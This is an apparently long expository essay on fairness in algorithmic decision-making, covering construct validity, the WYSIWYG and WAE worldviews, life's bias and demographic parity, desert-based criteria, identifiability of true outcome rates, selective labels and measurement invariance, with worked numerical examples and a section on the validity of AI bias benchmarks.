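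*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 under a value-added model one year and 96 the next. His case doesn't show how unreliable the model is overall. If such scores are percentile ranks of normally distributed estimates with a correlation of 0.5 between years, the scores of about one teacher in 3,000 would change by 90 points or more. The actual correlation between years across all teachers would be better evidence.

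High reliability would not rule out measurement bias either, because a test can take 0.2 off the score of everyone in group 1 every time. Detecting this bias requires assessing *construct validity*, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven kinds and treat as a matter of degree.

*Face validity* means that the measurements look plausible. Test scores are related to teaching, but a jump from 6 to 96 does not look plausible for an experienced teacher.

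*Content validity* means that the measure captures the whole construct and nothing else. It has three aspects. The first is whether people agree on what the construct means. The second, substantive validity, concerns what goes into the measure. EVAAS assumes that test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective. The third, structural validity, concerns how the measure's parts fit together. EVAAS adds teachers' effects, but a pupil might benefit from a good algebra teacher only if an earlier teacher had covered fractions.

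*Convergent validity* means agreement with other measures of the same construct that have already passed such tests. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Those reviews are evidence against the score only to the extent that they are trustworthy. Agreement can also be misleading when measures share a flaw. For example, COMPAS would probably agree with any other tool that uses arrests as a proxy for crimes.

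*Discriminant validity* means that the measure doesn't pick up other constructs. EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more pupils who were non-white, poor, learning English or receiving special education. Jacobs and Wallach discuss this finding in terms of consequences, but it also suggests that the scores partly measure which pupils a teacher has. They acknowledge that more effective teachers might avoid those schools, but consider it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequality.

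That judgement resembles WAE, applied to teachers at different schools. A discriminant test compares a measured gap with the expected gap, so it requires a prior view of how the construct differs between groups. A district could check that view, for example by following teachers who change schools, so the method isn't circular. It still requires assumptions like WYSIWYG and WAE, but has the advantage of treating them as hypotheses.

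*Predictive validity* means that the measure predicts related outcomes that were not used to construct it. For teachers, these could include whether their pupils later finish school. Predicting next year's test scores would be a weaker check, because it would only compare the proxy with itself. *Hypothesis validity* means that the measurements support plausible theories about the construct, such as the theory that teachers improve during their first years in the job. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that these two kinds of validity are not clearly distinct.

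*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Districts have used value-added scores to allocate resources and dismiss teachers, often with no way to appeal. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. A measurement can be accurate and still have bad effects, and in some cases calling it invalid for that reason confuses truth with usefulness. A wheelchair user's standing height, for example, may be correct to the millimetre and still be the wrong basis for designing their kitchen. With value-added scores, however, the consequences also reduce accuracy, because the scores become worse evidence of good teaching once teachers aim at the test.

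### Fairness as a contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach then apply the same reasoning to fairness itself. They call fairness an *essentially contested* construct because it has several meanings, some of them conflicting, and people use different ones in different contexts. In their view, Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what fairness is, rather than measuring the same thing in two ways. Northpointe wanted ratings to mean the same thing for both races, while ProPublica wanted the errors to be comparable. The mathematics hid this choice of values from the people it affected.

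They also doubt that comparing rates can capture most of what people mean by fairness. They cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who distinguishes four ideas of equal opportunity, and estimate that rate comparisons could express one or two of them at most. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critiques from outside computer science, reports a related argument by Ben Green and Lily Hu. They argue that equal error rates don't show whether a tool has a just purpose, and that a score for reoffending may encourage judges to see locking people up as the main aim of a sentence.

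Jacobs and Wallach see individual and group fairness as rival values, but Binns argues that both can serve the same values. A college concerned about disadvantage can adjust scores for a whole group. It can also give extra credit for an exam taken in a second language, which builds the same concern into its measure of similarity between individuals. Binns is persuasive about individual and group fairness, but his argument doesn't resolve the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica.

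### Does a criterion still follow from a belief about the data?

If fairness has several meanings, a belief about the data isn't enough to select a criterion. The literature contains good evidence of this, because it links equal false positive rates to opposite worldviews. Binns associates them with the assumption of structural bias, which he equates with WAE. Yeom and Tschantz derive equalized odds, which includes equal false positive rates, from WYSIWYG. Their derivation adds a premise about what fairness requires, namely that a gap in predictions should not exceed the true gap.

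Friedler and colleagues wanted to separate beliefs from mechanisms, so that people could choose a belief and prove which mechanisms were compatible with it. But their theorems also involve a choice of values, because "fairness" in their sense protects similar individuals, while "non-discrimination" protects groups. Their claim still holds once someone has chosen between these goals, since a belief about the data then helps to determine which mechanism will achieve the chosen goal.

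The disputes are not only about values either, because people who agree on what fairness means can still reach opposite verdicts on a model. Suppose two auditors at the college that once admitted all 200 applicants agree that the model should miss the same share of successful students in each group. One trusts the register and approves the model. The other rejects it, knowing that it missed most of the 20 students in group 1 who transferred and finished elsewhere.

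### Bias tests for AI models

Researchers who evaluate AI models face the same ambiguity. They mostly use *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles presenting the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity.

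In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend turning a broad concept into an explicit definition before building anything to measure it. They criticise two well-known tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for going straight from a loose definition to a set of questions. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for such definitions and a worksheet for checking them.

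In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks for bias often agreed weakly with one another. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. The design of the test seemed to affect the rankings more than the kind of bias being tested.

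BBQ is one of two benchmarks especially relevant to WAE. In one example, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must identify which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. This is correct even if men and women differ in average strength, because an average can't settle the question for two particular people. A model could fail because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy rankings correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

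DecodingTrust-Fair has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from a list of facts that includes race and gender. It then scores the predictions by demographic parity. Models that did well on tests of knowledge tended to do worse on this benchmark. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so score worse. If recorded incomes are roughly accurate, the factual reading of WAE can't justify this scoring rule. The justification has to be the normative reading, or some other reason why predictions should be equal when incomes are not.

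Weak agreement between bias benchmarks might mean that some are bad measures, or that they measure different things under the same name. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. Differences in the models' general ability could also explain many of the rankings.

### Constructs with no true value

The argument so far depends on each person having a true value for a construct once it is defined. A more radical objection is that no such value exists for constructs such as "propensity to commit crime" and "merit". On this view, an institution's records can't be right or wrong about these constructs, because there is no true value to compare the records with.

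Recidivism shows why the objection is appealing. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of risk assessment tools, lists rival definitions of recidivism that differ in when the follow-up period starts, how long it lasts and which event counts as failure. Weinberg reports that Rodrigo Ochigame and colleagues complain that researchers claim to predict crime when their data contain only arrests, convictions or imprisonment. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the problem this way: "Crime is only found where policing activity happens."

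These observations support a weaker conclusion than the radical one. An unreported burglary still happened, and the complaint that police records miss some crimes makes sense only if those crimes exist outside the records. Someone who defines crime as whatever the police record makes WYSIWYG true by definition, and can't also say that the police over-record crime in some neighbourhoods.

The radical objection is stronger when the construct is a disposition than when it is an event. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of committing a burglary within two years if he leaves prison with a job and a home, and a 40% chance if he has neither. His "propensity" depends on his circumstances, so no single number describes it. Merit has the same problem. If one applicant writes excellent essays and another excels in timed exams, a college that switches from coursework to exams can reverse their order of merit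 even though neither applicant has changed.

Naming the circumstances answers much of this. "The chance of burglary within two years if released with a job and a home" is a definite quantity, even though it is hard to estimate. "Potential at birth" is harder to define, because the ranking of two children might reverse under a different upbringing. Until someone specifies the upbringing, neither the claim that two groups have equal potential at birth nor its denial has a clear meaning.

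### Choosing a standard that nobody observes

In 2016 Friedler and colleagues described construct space as containing the "desired" or "true" features of people. Desired and true features are different, since a college can desire a quality that it has defined badly or that doesn't exist. In 2021 they cautioned that construct spaces are provisional and denied that they are a Platonic ideal, a perfect form that exists independently of anyone's ideas about it. They thereby conceded part of the radical objection, because they treated the construct as a standard that people choose and can revise.

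A chosen standard can still have true values. Someone has to decide whether "height" includes shoes, or whether sitting height matters more than standing height, but after that decision a person's height is not a matter of opinion. The college with 200 former applicants could choose among at least three standards of success:

| Standard | Group 0 | Group 1 | Errors in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
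| Graduates from this college within six years | 60% | 40% | None |
| Completes a degree here or elsewhere | 60% | 60% | 20 students in group 1 |
| Has mastered the subject by graduation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

WYSIWYG is true under the first standard, and WAE is true under the second. Two people could agree about everything that happened to the 200 students and still disagree about which worldview is right, because whether the register is biased depends on what it is supposed to record.

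Decision-makers can define the construct as whatever they have already recorded and still use the more impressive name. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS's documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, but also presents the tool as an objective way of estimating how likely someone is to reoffend. Defining recidivism as a new arrest makes the labels nearly correct by definition, but a judge wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend. Conversely, someone who wants WAE to be true can choose a construct so remote from any record that no evidence could count against the claim.

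A college that chooses a standard nobody observes, such as mastery of the subject, should therefore say in advance what evidence would show that its register was wrong, such as graduates who fail an independent exam or students who left early and pass it. If no result could change the college's mind about any student, the standard would have no effect on its judgments, and it would be judging students by the register alone.

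The people who build the measure also should not make the choice alone. Wallach and colleagues separate debates about what a concept should mean from debates about whether an instrument measures it well, partly so that policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities can join the debates about meaning. For example, a student who transferred can argue about whether finishing a degree elsewhere counts as success, even though they may not be able to check a model's false negative rate.

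## Whether unjust causes of real differences count as error

Suppose a college defines the construct as an applicant's skill in mathematics on the day of application, and its exam measures this skill accurately. Applicants in group 1 are less skilled on average because the state spent less on their schools. WYSIWYG is true because the scores are accurate. But these applicants lost marks because of something they couldn't control, just as they would have if the exam had been biased.

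Friedler and colleagues cover real differences with unjust causes under the normative reading of "We're All Equal" (WAE), in which the college treats the groups as equal although they differ. They give the quality of a neighbourhood school as an example of a cause that the decision should ignore. A college that takes this view and a college that believes the groups really are equal would both equalise admission rates. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both because they see the "same mathematical outcome".

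The rule is the same, but Theorem 4.3 doesn't automatically protect both colleges. It assumes that the groups are close together in construct space, and in actual skill they are not. To use the theorem, the college has to change the construct to the skill applicants would have if their schools had been equally good. Under that construct, an exam that measures present skill perfectly counts as biased. Friedler and colleagues give a similar example in which a college wants to act as a social equaliser and the construct describes applicants as they would be with equal class backgrounds.

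Calling both problems bias hides a practical difference. If the exam understates the skill of group 1's applicants, they are ready for the course, but if it is accurate, many of them need extra teaching first. Dwork and colleagues warn that an organisation could select unqualified members of a group and then use their failure to justify future discrimination. A college that admitted badly taught students and gave them no help could unintentionally produce the same evidence.

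In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) use separate names for the two problems. *Statistical bias* is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, which can come from unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. *Societal bias* exists when accurate data reflect objectionable social structures. They argue that even a perfect measurement of crime would be societally biased, partly because a society's injustices also affect what it defines as a crime.

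### Potential and life's bias

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) reject the single axiom because it merges two stages of a person's life. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they distinguish people's native endowments from the abilities they later develop. They add a *potential space* for the endowments and reserve construct space for the developed abilities. They use *life's bias* to mean inequalities, such as those in schools and in parents' income and connections, that lead people with the same potential to develop different abilities.

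WAE then splits into two claims, that groups have equal potential and that groups have equal realized abilities. Someone can hold both, either or neither. In this made-up case only the claim about potential is true:

| | Average in group 0 | Average in group 1 | Source of the new gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |
| Realized skill | 0.7 | 0.6 | Life's bias |
| Recorded score | 0.7 | 0.5 | Measurement bias |

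A college should add 0.1 to each score in group 1 if it only wants to correct its exam, or 0.2 if it also wants to make up for the schools.

Calling an inequality life's bias does not imply that it is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a genetic disease that is more common in one population. If the health service spends more on detecting and treating it in that population, the extra care counts as life's bias but is plausibly just, since it offsets a disadvantage that nobody chose. Mitchell and colleagues instead place societal bias between the world as it is and the "world as it should and could be". Hertweck and colleagues point out that this ideal world is never defined and that defining it requires a moral theory.

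### From measurement bias to injustice

Hertweck and colleagues begin by extracting a rule from the 2016 paper and then revise it in steps:

| Proposition | A decision-maker should use demographic parity if and only if |
|---|---|
| 3.3 | there is measurement bias, and the groups have equal realized abilities |
| 4.1 | the groups have equal potential, and there is measurement bias or life's bias |
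| 4.2 | the groups have equal potential, and there is measurement bias or unjust life's bias |
| 4.3 (when there is no measurement bias) | the groups have equal potential, and there is unjust life's bias |

Proposition 3.3 rules out parity at the college with the accurate exam, however bad the schools were. Hertweck and colleagues think this will dissatisfy anyone interested in fairness as a moral idea. In the 2016 paper, "fairness" and "non-discrimination" refer to mathematical properties. Similarity in ability is a doubtful standard of fair treatment if injustice has shaped the abilities.

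They reach Proposition 4.1 through a lending example from Binns. A lender's records show that women have repaid their loans less often than men. This difference could come from measurement bias if lenders have been more lenient towards men and allowed them to pay late, so that women and men who are equally good at repaying have different credit histories. It could also come from life's bias if more women are single parents, which makes repaying harder. Binns argues that the lender should consider parity if the difference is unjust, whichever reason explains it.

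Hertweck and colleagues argue that measurement bias and life's bias both seem unfair because they disadvantage people for things they are not responsible for. A woman controls neither the leniency that lenders show to men nor the social structures that leave more women raising children alone. If this lack of responsibility is the reason for correcting measurement bias, it is also a reason for correcting life's bias.

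The two cases still differ in how likely women are to repay. If leniency explains the whole gap, women who get loans on the same terms as men will repay as often as men do. If single parenthood explains it, parity in approvals risks giving loans to some borrowers who can't repay, as Wachter and colleagues warned. Mitchell and colleagues note that the ability to repay may depend strongly on the terms of a loan, and that a lender could offer longer loans at lower interest. For a single parent, such terms would address the cause of the problem more than parity in approvals would.

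Hertweck and colleagues consider Proposition 4.1 too broad because some of life's bias may be just. Proposition 4.2 therefore limits the correction to life's bias that is unjust, and Proposition 4.3 leaves out measurement bias to simplify the argument. They call the condition in Proposition 4.3 "We're All Equal But There Is Injustice".

Both of these versions depend on whether there is injustice, but they should also depend on how much of the gap it explains. Suppose two groups with equal potential are 0.20 apart in skill, with 0.15 from free choices and 0.05 from bad schools. Proposition 4.3 calls for parity, which would also remove the 0.15 that is just. Hertweck and colleagues allow a decision-maker to enforce parity only partly, but as a compromise with other goals such as profit. In this example, fairness itself would require removing only the 0.05 that comes from bad schools.

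### Which of life's biases are unjust

*Luck egalitarianism* is the view that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them. Rawls is more permissive and accepts inequalities that reflect people's unequal talents and motivation, provided that social class at birth doesn't influence them and that institutions give the least advantaged the best prospects possible. If a talented surgeon earns more than a less talented porter, a luck egalitarian objects that neither chose their talent. Rawls can accept the difference if the porter is better off than under any other arrangement. Hertweck and colleagues say that the two views often agree in practice, and that American society is arguably very unjust by both.

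The disagreement about talent matters less for Proposition 4.3 than one might expect. If the groups have equal potential, talent can explain differences within each group but not a gap between them. Demographic parity doesn't remove those differences within groups, so a luck egalitarian who thinks it unjust to reward talent would still have a complaint about admissions under parity.

Hertweck and colleagues admit that a gap between whole groups that started out equal seems unlikely to be just, because something outside people's control must have led one group to choose differently from the other. Their best example of a gap that might be just comes from reading to children at bedtime. Some people hold that the advantage this gives is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than others. A luck egalitarian would disagree, because children don't choose their parents.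 The example of the genetic disease doesn't show a just gap between equal groups either, since it assumes unequal potential, and Proposition 4.2 calls for parity only when potential is equal. For a luck egalitarian, then, Propositions 4.1 and 4.2 may be equivalent.

Choice is also an unreliable way to separate just differences from unjust ones. Binns mentions critics who object that someone who freely gives up a lucrative career to help others should not end up much worse off for it. People may also settle for less because they expect less, so a choice can itself reflect an injustice. Friedler and colleagues report the economist John Roemer's suggestion that the real disagreement is about the age up to which society should level the playing field and after which people's own efforts should count.

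Some of life's bias happens after the decision. Binns points out that racism or sexism at a college can reduce a student's chance of success there. A college that used an accurate forecast of graduation to choose among applicants would then count its own injustice against them.

### A disease that injustice makes more common

Hertweck and colleagues then argue that Proposition 4.3 is false in both directions. In their first counterexample, the groups have equal potential and there is injustice, but parity would still be wrong.

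They imagine a severe disorder that is painful and greatly shortens life. All children have the same underlying risk of being born with it, but the risk rises if the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. Employers discriminate against mothers in the green group, so many are poor and have to live near chemical factories. As a result, the disorder is more common among green children than among orange children.

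Doctors can cure the disorder with an expensive therapy during pregnancy, but the therapy causes a migraine about once a month. The migraines are worth accepting for someone who would otherwise have the disorder, but are a pointless harm for anyone else. A harmless examination predicts the disorder perfectly.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 green pregnancies and 5 of 1,000 orange pregnancies are affected. The clinic treats all 25, so it treats the green group four times as often and violates parity. To equalise the rates, it would have to leave 15 green children with the disorder, give 15 healthy orange children migraines, or do some of each.

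Hertweck and colleagues argue that nobody has even a weak claim against the perfect predictor, because everyone already gets the decision that is best for them. Any change would make someone worse off and nobody better off. This argument is stronger than the usual utilitarian one, which allows harm to some people if others gain more.

Proposition 4.3 is a universal rule, so this one counterexample refutes it, and the counterexample doesn't depend on any disputed theory of justice. The green families' grievance is against the employers and the factories, and withholding treatment from the families' children would not address it.

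Scarcity makes parity look worse, which weakens the possible reply that the rule applies only to scarce benefits and this clinic never runs out of treatments. If the clinic had only 10 treatments, a lottery among the 25 affected children would give each a 40% chance and treat 8 green children and 2 orange children on average. Parity would treat 5 from each group, curing every affected orange child but only a quarter of the affected green children.

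A better reply is that the rule should apply only to benefits that everyone wants. According to Mitchell and colleagues, one reason for parity is that people may prefer one decision whatever their outcome would be, as with college admission or release from jail. Healthy people, by contrast, don't want this therapy. Hertweck and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that many familiar benefits can also do harm. A university may be too demanding for a student, and a parolee who reoffends returns to prison with a worse record.

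Their answer is only partly convincing. A badly prepared applicant can reasonably want a place and accept the risk of failing, whereas a healthy person has no reason to accept the migraines. The counterexample therefore refutes the general rule but does not settle whether unequal schools justify parity in admissions.

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, defended parity at the same conference against earlier objections from Dwork and colleagues and from Hardt and colleagues, calling the case against it "rather weak". Dwork and colleagues' examples show that a decision-maker can satisfy parity and still treat people badly, so a defender can accept them and require more than parity. The disease example is harder to answer because achieving parity is itself the harm. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness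 make some subgroups significantly worse off.

### Rescue after a flood

In the other counterexample, parity seems right although there has been no injustice. After a flood, a model allocates rescue drones between a dense city, where most orange people live, and sparsely populated suburbs, where most green people live. A drone is more likely to rescue someone in the city, so maximising the number of lives saved means sending most drones there. As a result, an orange person is perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green person.

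Hertweck and colleagues remove every condition in Proposition 4.3. They suppose that people are born with a disposition to live in one place or the other, and that the groups live apart only because of a slight, innate preference for neighbours from their own group. Because everyone still needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb, they conclude that both groups should have the same chance of rescue.

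Hertweck and colleagues concede that this example is less robust than the disease example, and it can look weak when worked through with numbers. Suppose 400 people are stranded in each place, and each of 100 drones can rescue four people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending every drone to the city saves 400 people. Parity sends 20 to the city and 80 to the suburbs, saving 80 people in each. Someone who didn't know where they would be during the flood would have a 50% chance of rescue under the first plan and 20% under parity. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise between equal chances and lives saved. This is enough for their argument because they count partial enforcement as using parity.

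The argument is also about places more than groups. An orange person in the suburbs has the same complaint as a green neighbour. If enough green people lived in the city, the rescue service could equalise the groups' chances by searching for green people there, without ever sending a drone to the suburbs.

Someone who believes that parity depends on WAE can agree with the verdict. If the construct is need for rescue, then the groups are equal and the model has used a bad proxy, ease of rescue. Proposition 3.3 then supports parity. On this reading, the flood example shows that parity doesn't require injustice, but not that parity can be right when groups differ in what matters.

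### What people deserve

The flood example draws on Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, who start from what people deserve. Let D be what a person should receive based only on the things for which they are morally accountable, and let A be what they actually receive. The person's advantage from the model is

U = A − D

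Equality of opportunity, in the version they call Rawlsian, requires people with the same D to have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their circumstances. Different assumptions about D and A then produce different fairness criteria:

| Criterion | What people deserve (D) | What people receive (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction |
| Equalized odds | The label | The prediction |
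| Predictive parity | The prediction | The label |

Predictive parity needs a luck egalitarian version of the principle, because D depends on the model. Heidari and colleagues argue that a prediction can be a reasonable measure of what people deserve by comparing it to drink-driving laws, which punish drivers for the risk they create whether or not they crash.

In this account, a label can be accurate and still be the wrong measure of what someone deserves. A college that uses equalized odds treats everyone who failed to graduate as equally deserving, including those who failed because of bad schools. Heidari and colleagues warn that labels may reflect past injustice and that nobody should use equalized odds without examining the assumption that people with the same label are equally deserving.

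Their assumption for demographic parity is stronger than it needs to be, since a college rarely believes that all applicants deserve the same. It is enough that D has the same distribution in both groups. If people with the same D also have the same chance of a favourable prediction, the rate in either group is

Pr[Ŷ = 1] = Σ Pr[Ŷ = 1 | D = d] × Pr[D = d]

where the sum runs over all values of d. Nothing on the right depends on the group, so the rates are equal. For example, if half of each group deserves a place, and the college admits 80% of those people and 20% of the others, it admits 50% of each group. This is WAE with desert as the construct, and it is a more defensible form of the normative reading, because two groups can be equally deserving even if they are not equally skilled.

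Heidari and colleagues use four job applicants to show that who should have the same prospects depends on the theory of justice. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian version of equality of opportunity, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects. The luck egalitarian version, which comes from Roemer, compares people's ranks among applicants of their own sex. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben first among the men, so they should have the same prospects, and Alice may get a better job than Bob. The repair by Feldman and colleagues also compares ranks within groups, using test scores. On the luck egalitarian view, it is fair only if the whole gap between the groups comes from circumstances.

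Some theories don't hold the employer responsible for earlier injustice. Under *formal* equality of opportunity, a job must be open to everyone with the relevant qualifications. If prejudice keeps women out of higher education, an employer who ignores sex and asks every applicant for the same degree still meets this standard. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) lists merit and efficiency as two standard objections to parity. Life's bias weakens the objection from merit, because a degree partly reflects who had the chance to earn one. But the employer may still need the skills that the degree represents, so the objection from efficiency is just as strong.

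Groups with equal approval rates can also need unequal effort to get approved. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) compares male and female borrowers whose credit scores were statistically indistinguishable but whose loans differed in size and price. A group with larger loans relative to property value will typically need to raise its income or cut its borrowing by more to get approved, even if the lender accepts both groups equally often.

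### Correcting the prediction or the decision

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) proposes that predictions should describe the world as it is, including the effects of injustice, and that the rule for distributing benefits should correct for those effects. For example, suppose women take longer to find work because employers discriminate against them. If an employment office forced its forecasts to be equal for men and women, it would lose the information it needs to offer these women more help.

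*"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) instead defines fairness by the probabilities that would hold in a fair world, where groups may or may not be identical. This suits a college that wants to know what applicants would have achieved at equally good schools. It would be disastrous for the clinic. In a fair world the green mothers would not live near the factories, and perhaps only 5 of their 1,000 children would have the disorder, but the clinic has 20 to treat.

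The division of labour works less well when people use a model's output directly. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives Google's image search as an example of a system whose norm is the world as it should be. Users see the search results without anyone first applying a separate rule to them.

When only some causes of a gap are unjust, a decision-maker can try to correct for those alone. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) divides the gap in predictions into a direct effect of group membership, an indirect effect through things that membership influences, such as schooling, and a spurious part from other links between membership and the predictions. The strictest version of its criterion requires all three to be zero, but a decision-maker can drop some of these requirements on grounds of business necessity. This comes closer to the moral argument than Proposition 4.2 does,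 but it requires knowing what caused the gap.

Lenders already disregard some accurate information for moral reasons. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a pretrial risk tool that stopped counting old failures to appear in court. A bankruptcy from 11 years ago may still help predict default. People can support the time limit because they think a borrower has been held responsible for it long enough, without believing the record was wrong.

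## What the recorded data alone cannot show

To correct a gap between two groups, a court or lender has to know how large the true gap is. Suppose that over two years the police record an offence by 30% of the people in group 0 and 20% of those in group 1. At least three accounts of what people really did fit these figures:

| Account | True offence rates (groups 0 and 1) | Share of offenders the police record | Recorded rates |
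|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 30% and 20% | 100% and 100% | 30% and 20% |
| Equal offending | 40% and 40% | 75% and 50% | 30% and 20% |
| Reversed gap | 30% and 40% | 100% and 50% | 30% and 20% |

WYSIWYG is true if the records are complete, and WAE is true if the groups offend at the same rate. Both are false if group 1 offends more even though the police record fewer of its members.

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The true gap in this example is not identifiable, and neither is its direction. (The α of Yeom and Tschantz would be 1 both with complete records and with the reversed gap, because it ignores direction.)

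The police can also record people who did nothing. Let p be a group's true rate, m the share of its offenders whom the records miss, and w the share of its non-offenders whom the records wrongly list. Then

recorded rate = (1 − m) × p + w × (1 − p)

If the police miss 10% of the offenders in group 0 and wrongly list 10% of the non-offenders, a true offending rate of 25% also appears as 30%, because 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 75 = 30.

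Each group has its own p, m and w, so two groups give two equations with six unknowns. WYSIWYG sets every m and w to zero, which leaves one solution. WAE only makes the two values of p equal, so the gap is zero, but even if no records are false, the common rate could be anything from 30% to 100%. Inferring preferences from behaviour poses a similar problem, since a choice can reflect either what someone wants or a mistake.

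### Why more data and better models do not help

Sampling error in the recorded rates is up to about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people in each group, and about 0.1 points with a million. A larger sample estimates the left-hand side of the equation more precisely, but it can't distinguish the three accounts, because they all predict the same left-hand side.

Adding features such as age or address splits each group into smaller ones. Every smaller group has its own equation, but also its own p, m and w.

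High accuracy on the recorded labels does not support WYSIWYG either. A model that predicts every record correctly has 100% label accuracy under all three accounts. Its accuracy on true offences is also 100% if the records are complete, but it is 90% for group 0 and 80% for group 1 if the groups offend equally.

A model can even become more accurate on the recorded data by learning its bias. Suppose half of group 1 lives in a neighbourhood where the police record every offence, and half lives where they record none. In both places 40% of people offend. The recorded rates are 40% and 0%, which average to 20%. A model that knows only each person's neighbourhood ranks a random recorded offender above a random other member of the group 81% of the time, counting ties as half. For true offences the figure is 50%, the same as guessing, because neighbourhood predicts only whether an offence is recorded.

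A model cannot reliably learn both the recording errors and the true outcomes from the recorded data alone, because several different models fit the records equally well and some of them may be biased. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the user to supply the error rates. The user describes a suspected bias in a short program, for example that a lender rejects 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay. The model then learns to predict true outcomes that would produce the recorded ones under that bias. Adriaensen and colleagues take the error rates from knowledge of the field, or estimate them from a small sample in which each person has both a biased and an unbiased label.

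### Outcomes that nobody records

Sometimes every label is correct but some people have no label, such as applicants a lender or employer turns down and defendants a court detains. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan. The lender approves 800 from group 0 and 400 from group 1, and 10% of the borrowers in each group default. Let s be the share approved, q the default rate among them, and u the rate at which the refused applicants would have defaulted. The rate for all applicants is

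p = s × q + (1 − s) × u

The lender knows s and q, but u could be anything from 0% to 100%. The true rate is therefore between 8% and 28% in group 0 and between 4% and 64% in group 1. Either group could have the higher true rate, even though borrowers from both groups default equally often and the lender records each default correctly.

A common solution is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with identical files. This assumption fails if the loan officer knew something that isn't in the file. If an applicant mentioned that he was about to lose his job, he was riskier than his file suggests. If the officer refused people out of prejudice, the refused applicants may have been as safe as the approved ones or safer. The file doesn't show which of these happened.

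Courts have both problems, because some of their labels are missing and the rest record arrests instead of offences.

### Equal prediction does not show equal measurement

Psychologists have long wanted to check tests for bias without observing ability directly. One approach is to compare scores with a later result, such as college grades. A test has *predictive invariance* if people with the same score get the same later result on average, whatever their group. A college can check this from its records, and an influential 1968 definition of test bias relies on it. *Measurement invariance* instead requires that people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever their group.

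*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) reports a result by the psychologist Roger Millsap about a standard model in which a single underlying ability produces the scores. In this model, a test cannot have both measurement invariance and selection invariance if the groups differ in that ability, except in a few unusual cases.

The reason is that tests are imprecise. Suppose ability averages 60 in group 0 and 50 in group 1, and a test measures both groups in exactly the same way. Within each group, 80% of the variation in scores comes from ability and the rest from luck. The best estimate of someone's ability is then

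expected ability = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

Among people who score 70, the average ability is 68 in group 0 and 66 in group 1. High scores are partly due to luck, and people from the group with the lower average needed more luck, on average, to reach 70. If grades depend on ability in the same way in both groups, students from group 1 will get lower grades on average than students from group 0 with the same score. An auditor who requires the same score to predict the same grades in both groups would reject this test, even though it measures everyone equally well.

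Now suppose the test takes 2.5 points off every score in group 1. A score of 70 in that group corresponds to 72.5 on the fair test, so expected ability is 0.8 × 72.5 + 0.2 × 50, or 68. Expected ability is now the same in both groups at every score, so the biased test passes. Borsboom and colleagues mention Millsap's similar result that adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group can make a test predict equally.

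The same data can also make a fair test seem biased for or against a group, depending on whether students are matched by test score or by grades. Suppose grades measure ability as fairly and precisely as the original test. Among students with the same test score, those in group 1 get lower grades, so the test seems to favour them. But among students with the same grades, those in group 1 had lower test scores, so the test seems biased against them.

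This matters because American studies typically find that students from lower-scoring minorities get lower grades than their test scores predict. Some researchers have taken this as evidence that the tests favour these students. Borsboom and colleagues reply that imprecision alone could produce the pattern if the groups differ in ability, although they accept that the groups may not differ and that the pattern may have other causes. Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which such a difference can appear even though the test and the grades both measure ability the same way in each group.

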